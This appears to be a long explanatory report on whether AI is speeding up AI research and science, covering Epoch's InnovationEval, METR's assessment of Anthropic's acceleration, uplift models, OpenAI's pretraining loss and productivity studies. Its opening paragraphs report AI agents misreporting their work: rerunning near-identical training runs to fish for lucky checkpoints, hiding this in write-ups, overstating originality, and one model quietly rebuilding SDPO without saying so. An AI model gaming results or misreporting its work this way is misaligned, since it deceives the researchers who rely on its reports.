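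Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

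Both agents overstated their results. When they were struggling, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. A researcher who delegated a project to either agent would have to check everything it reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

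While Epoch was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. That should have made the task much easier, but they still fell short of the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. This suggests that the agents had trouble making a good idea work, as well as any trouble they had coming up with one.

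The evaluation's main weakness is that it compares the agents' work with only one method. Another paper might have been easier or harder for them to match, and a result about post-training may not apply to pretraining or model architecture. Epoch also picked SDPO after it had succeeded, while most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail too. This choice probably makes the agents in InnovationEval look worse, whereas choosing moments when people had gone wrong made Claude look better in Anthropic's test of next steps. A closer comparison would give several teams of people the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours, and count how many matched SDPO.

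### Work without an answer key

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's time-horizon measure, along with more open-ended work (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that call for judgment.

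In one of two tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is a normal part of the work of METR's researchers. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear the bar without being useful, since otherwise the two findings would contradict each other.

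Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its staff than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

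### Can models learn research judgment?

One explanation for these results is that research judgment is hard to train. Models have improved quickly at coding and maths partly through reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell success from failure. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether choosing one research direction over another was right, and even then nobody knows what the other direction would have produced. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power might not give models the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Developing that judgment could take a new idea as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's frontier models.

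Anthropic alternatively suggests that research judgment may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles. The comparison isn't very strong, because the internet is full of jokes and explanations of them, whereas published papers rarely record the decisions behind a project.

But AI companies may be building that missing record now. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents log every negative result and dead end, and suggest using the logs to train later agents. Anthropic's test of next steps also turned ordinary work sessions into hundreds of decisions, each with a verdict. A company could in principle train a model on such verdicts, although the model might then learn to make decisions the judge rates highly instead of better ones.

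The available trends all suggest improvement. Claude got better at choosing next steps, METR's ratings for designing evaluations went up, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year ago would have. However, each trend is based on little data. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the November update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

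AI might also speed up research without acquiring much judgment. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if people had to set every direction, each could direct far more work. Wen and colleagues go further and ask whether research needs taste at all, or only a wide variety of ideas. An agent that can easily test a hundred ideas may find the one that an excellent researcher would have picked first.

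Models do research without human direction best when tests are quick and the score is trustworthy. In the weak-to-strong study, each training run took less than two hours. A team whose full-size run takes a month, as SmolLM3's did, can't try a hundred ideas at that scale. InnovationEval also let its agents run experiments, but they used some of them to pursue high scores that came from chance. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in safety research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. METR's researchers found that models do poorly at several tasks, including designing evaluations.

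The evidence so far fits a delay better than a permanent limit, but it gives little indication of how long the delay will be. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. In all the tests above, a person had already chosen the problem or the kind of thing to invent. A harder test would be to give a model a research budget, let it choose its own problems, and compare its findings after a year with a human team's.

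## Is AI research moving faster as a result?

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024, but its models aren't necessarily improving eight times as fast. Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. Uplift can be much larger than the acceleration factor because better models also require computing power and training time, which faster researchers can't supply.

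### What people believe about their own speed

The easiest way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to ask them, but they may think it sped them up when it slowed them down. In early 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects (METR, 2026). The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

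The tools have improved so much since then that they no longer slow people down. But people may still misjudge how the tools affect their speed, because they don't see how long the same task would have taken without them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. In February 2026 METR called these data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

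Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose this developer has one such task and another that takes 5 hours with or without AI. Together they take 25 hours without AI and 7 with it, so AI makes the work about 3.6 times faster. If the developer submits only the second task, the trial would show no speed-up.

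METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That is a sign of reliance on AI but not of skill decay, since people used to taking an Uber can usually still walk.

Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains. In a company survey for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, heavy users gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average was about 12 in informal polls, where staff voted by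 adding emoji reactions to Slack messages.

The rise from 2 to 4 to 12 probably reflects some real improvement, but the three polls asked different people in different ways. METR treated the October figure as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reading of an earlier survey in its review of the company's February risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. People may also count work they would not otherwise have done. Someone who spends an afternoon with Claude building a tool that would have taken two weeks by hand might report a huge uplift, even though the tool did not justify two weeks of work.

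### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out uplift from the code itself. Kwa (2026) assumes that research output *Y* depends on the amount of code, *C*, and on everything else researchers do, *N*, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

$$Y = C^{\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. *α* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.83.

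This is more than Amdahl's law would allow, since a project that was half coding could never go more than twice as fast. Cobb-Douglas allows more because it lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

Nobody knows how far code can replace other research work, so Kwa also used a more general model. It has a parameter *σ*, which is 0 if code can't replace other work at all, 1 in the formula above, and higher if it replaces other work easily. If *s* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, and researchers divide their time as productively as they can, then uplift *U* and the growth in code *M* are

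$$U = \left(\alpha s^{\sigma-1} + 1 - \alpha\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)} \qquad M = \frac{s^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting *M* to 8 and *α* to one half gives these results:

| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less of their time coding, so coding must become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough.

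The result is more sensitive to *α*. An *α* of one half is roughly the median answer Kwa got when he asked people what was reasonable. If researchers spent only 30% of their time coding before AI, the first formula gives an uplift of 1.9.

Kwa's argument also assumes that people write only code that is worth their time. At a *σ* of 0, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, so Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that code and other work are at least partly interchangeable. But the rise could equally mean that much of the new code is of little use. Writing code with an agent is easy and often fun, and people may do more of it than their research needs.

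AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83 times, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. He doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level by late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Newer models would have to write far more lines for the same job than their predecessors did to account for the later rise.

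Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so even an uplift of 2.5 would not make it 2.5 times faster. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster, and Rush's 1.6 makes it only 1.3 times faster. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. That could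 be true even if its researchers were more than twice as productive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its November 2026 assessment, METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline requests for information, and METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models.

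METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Most of the team agreed with this judgment.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

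$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously had in two.

METR could include unreleased models, which it dated by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The later internal models are also above the old trend, which he argues makes a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely.

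The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other ways of doing the analysis, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. One important choice is the assumed distribution of task difficulty. A capability index has no natural unit, so analysts have to decide whether going from 80% to 90% on a hard benchmark is a bigger step than going from 40% to 50% on an easy one. If recent models have gained mostly on hard benchmarks, giving those gains more weight makes progress look faster. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't be used to determine which is right.

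METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the effects of the different causes multiply rather than add, the figure is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the figure at 1.7.

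AI seems to have sped up AI research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they were trying far more ideas.

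Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim covers only tasks with clear goals and gradable answers, and METR says it is uncertain how well progress on those tasks carries over to broader work. In the tests described earlier, models were much weaker at judging what was worth trying.

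Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

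METR disclosed some other limits on its independence. Criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

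### A factor of just under two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

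In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa describes both this version and a private one, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

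The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public report could reasonably have concluded that the threshold was some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

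In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### What else could explain the acceleration?

Extra compute would be the simplest alternative explanation, because models trained with more of it are usually better. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But researchers also use compute for experiments, and Anthropic has had more and more money to spend on compute and staff. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

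One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. However, the company was presumably also hiring between March 2024 and October 2025, and the old rate of progress already reflects that. Hiring would raise the acceleration factor only if the research staff grew faster than before or the new people were unusually good. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025 is consistent with either possibility.

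Some of the improvement may be specific to the benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmark-style questions without making it much more useful, and METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. When METR included other companies' models, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this could be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the second explanation is right, 1.4 would be the misleading figure. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, so these benchmarks are less useful for measuring the newest models.

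A new way of training models can also speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three of the four measures it tried. AI coding agents barely existed in April 2024, so a doubling in the pace of progress isn't by itself a sign that AI caused it.

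That earlier acceleration doesn't explain the new one, though, because METR's reference period starts in March 2024. Anthropic would need to have found another improvement of similar size in late 2025, or to have benefited late from the first. The second possibility has some support, since METR says Anthropic's progress was comparatively slow before October 2025. If the company was partly catching up, its pace may slow again once it has caught up.

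Of these alternatives, a slow reference period and tuning to benchmarks seem the most serious, because METR's public data can't rule out either. But neither makes it likely that AI contributed nothing. Anthropic's staff say they run experiments they would once have skipped, and the growth in code and delegated work is consistent with this. The size of AI's contribution is much less certain, and the public has little way to verify it.

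### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She argues in three steps that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

Researchers mainly improve software (algorithms and training methods). Models also improve because companies train them with more compute each year. Suppose that in a normal year software contributes 60 units of progress and growth in compute contributes 40. To double the total to 200 while compute still contributes 40, software must contribute 160, or about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

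Software research takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress 2.7 times as fast then requires about 7 times as much labour, and Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much.

New ideas also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months of faster progress, researchers need even more help from AI to keep up the pace. Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of about 10, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. She notes that this is close to the 12 that staff gave in the Slack polls.

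The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, software has to contribute 130 units in the example above, or about 2.2 times its usual amount. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, and without the third step, that requires an uplift of only about 4. This happens to match the March poll, but the match is no better a confirmation than the earlier one at 12.

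The same reasoning explains why large gains in coding speed previously had little effect on progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If that estimate and METR's are both about right, AI's effect on the pace of progress grew severalfold within a year.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

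The best comparable data from another company come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of thirteen of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on 22 November 2026. Pretraining loss is a simpler measure than benchmark performance, and Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt it as a common way to compare models and set shared safety standards.

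Log-perplexity is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

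Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. They would have expected a slowdown under standard scaling laws, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

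The sevenfold figure is high largely because progress was slow in the earlier period. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by less than 0.1 between 2022 and February 2026, and it fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. OpenAI's base models therefore seem to have improved very little on this measure for almost three years after GPT-4. GPT-4 came out at most about a year after GPT-3.5, so the loss was then falling by at least 0.08 a year, and the recent pace is at most about twice that. Returning to such a pace is still impressive, since the loss should be harder to reduce as it gets lower.

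The scores also don't show why the loss began to fall faster. OpenAI's available compute grew significantly in 2026, and a larger training run lowers the loss even if the methods stay the same. A company that had neglected pretraining in favour of reasoning might also find easy improvements when it returned to pretraining. Separating these causes from AI's help would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model and whether people or AI came up with the improvements. The sevenfold figure also shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's factor of 2, because a fixed drop in loss and a fixed rise in a benchmark index are different amounts of progress.

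### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

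This is the clearest evidence that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without making progress faster. It doesn't contradict METR's findings, because Google DeepMind may get less from its agents. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed in early 2026 that the company's speed-up was much lower than its rivals', because its models were substantially worse at coding and agentic work. The two findings are also closer than they first appear, since METR's lowest alternative estimate for Anthropic was 1.1, and an acceleration that small could easily look like a steady trend.

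In an interview published a month later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to take another view. He called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He may have been describing newer work than the October report covered, and he has reasons to sound optimistic because his company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

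Both statements could also be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a company needs more and more research labour just to keep its pace. AI could supply much of that extra labour, making it a major factor in every new model, while the capability index kept rising at the same rate. To find out, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast the index would have risen without AI.

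## Do more code and more papers bring more innovation?

Outside the AI companies, researchers can often track extra output further, from code to a released product or from an idea to a tested finding. In both software and science, AI has increased output much more at the early stages of the work than at the late ones, with mathematics as the main exception.

### A company that ordered a doubling

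In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, which the company measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared codebase.) The company did not cap the use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

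The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The share of pull requests that were merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%.

AI may not explain all of this increase. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already more productive, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate its effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive. The rest of the increase appeared among all developers at once in early 2026. It could have come from better models and automated review, or from something unrelated to AI, so AI's true effect is between 1.5 and 2.09.

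Developers probably did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. AI writes longer code, by a factor of 1.83 on Kwa's central estimate, so a 61-line change now does about as much as a 33-line change did before. That is close to the old median, so the increase in pull requests probably reflects more completed work. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

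Reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which more than tripled in number while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against slower damage. Developers undo a change only if somebody notices that it is faulty and decides to undo it rather than patch it. Code that works today but is hard to modify next year would not show up in this measure. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

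Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The company's core product dates from 2012, so AI may have helped least with the code its customers relied on most. The study did not measure whether customers got a better product.

### Where the gains disappear

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through to the finished software. They used internal Microsoft data to help identify when each developer first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-users would have been less reliable, because many people who seem not to use AI use it privately.

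The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity is a rise in commits. Much of the extra code never reaches a commit, since 17 times as many lines produce less than three times as many commits. The next large drop comes after the pull request, when people have to review and merge the changes and decide what to release.

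Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, the *σ* in Kwa's model, at 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, the output *Y* of a stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is what arrives from the previous stage and *H* is human effort. Both start at 1. If *X* doubles and people work no harder, output rises by 21%. If *X* rises seventeenfold, output rises by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with an elasticity this low, any weights would produce a ceiling.

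But the number of releases may understate the gain. A team that publishes monthly updates will publish twelve a year whether each contains three improvements or ten. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to find out whether people were getting more from the software.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store but with little change on SourceForge, a software download site. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four platforms. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are bad or people need more time to discover the good ones.

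These figures leave out improvements to existing apps. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code that AI companies produce. An internal tool with ten users could be very valuable if those users are training a frontier model. The marketplaces are better evidence about consumer software, where AI has so far produced many more products but no visible increase in their use.

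### More hypotheses than experiments

In science, the slow stage is often a laboratory experiment. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. Among those who reported a net time saving, the average was almost seven hours a week (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). They reported putting most of that time back into research.

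Some of the time saved goes to checking the AI's work. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checks. For someone in that group who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

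A longer list of untested ideas helps only if scientists have the research judgment to pick the best ones. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI lengthens its list from 20 ideas to 200. If the laboratory picks at random, it will make no more discoveries than before when the new ideas are as good as the old ones, and fewer when they are worse on average.

The survey did not measure how good the hypotheses were. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Codreanu suspects many are worth considering and is optimistic that AI could help rank them. The tests of research judgment described earlier give less reason for optimism, at least about current models.

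Automating the experiments themselves would help more directly. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that machines can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be extremely expensive.

The survey also has weaknesses. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google sells the kind of tools the survey covered. Scientists may also misjudge how much time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Their backlog of ideas is probably easier to judge, because they can see the list getting longer.

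Scientists also write more papers with AI. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). The study linked language model use to as many as 60% more manuscripts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites rises of 24% to 89% from an analysis of 2.1 million preprints, with some of the largest among non-native English speakers. This pattern suggests that AI is removing a barrier to writing. That is valuable if good findings were going unpublished, but it doesn't mean that scientists are finding more.

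Writing with AI may also make good papers harder to recognise. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but among papers written with AI they are less likely to be. Editors can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, and have to spend more time on each paper while the number of submissions is growing.

### Are scientists crowding into fewer topics?

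More papers would also bring less innovation if they all studied the same topics. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

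To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took 1,000 random AI papers from a field, found the centre *c* of the group, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers that didn't use AI. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of their subfields.

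The 4.63% comes from comparing two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Requarth reports it as a shrinking of the range of topics under investigation, and the study's abstract has similar wording. But fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the rest could still cover as many topics as ever. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists abandoned other topics to work on those that suit AI.

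Part of the gap may also come from how the papers are compared. AI papers share vocabulary such as "neural network", which probably places them closer together even when their topics differ. Papers that all use X-ray crystallography might look narrow for the same reason. A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that share some other method.

The threefold difference in publications has a similar problem. Hao and colleagues class scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If 1% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 5 papers would have about a 5% chance of counting as a user, and one with 50 papers would have about a 40% chance. AI users would look more productive even if AI did not help them publish more. An advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, so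 this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Does AI cause the narrowing?

AI might draw scientists towards crowded topics, or it might appeal to people who already work on them. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used more AI where more data was available. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost nothing to do with it. This counts against the idea that AI simply attracts people who already work on popular topics, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed topic. A geologist with a large archive of seismic records, for example, may have studied the same question for twenty years before trying a neural network on it.

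Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. A better test would follow individual scientists before and after they start using AI, as He and colleagues did with developers, and check whether their topics move closer to everyone else's.

AI could plausibly cause such a move. About half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported more ambition and broader research agendas. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the messages of 1,819 academic users and found that scientists exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. If thousands of people ask the same model, they may get similar suggestions, much as the agents in the weak-to-strong study converged without separate starting points.

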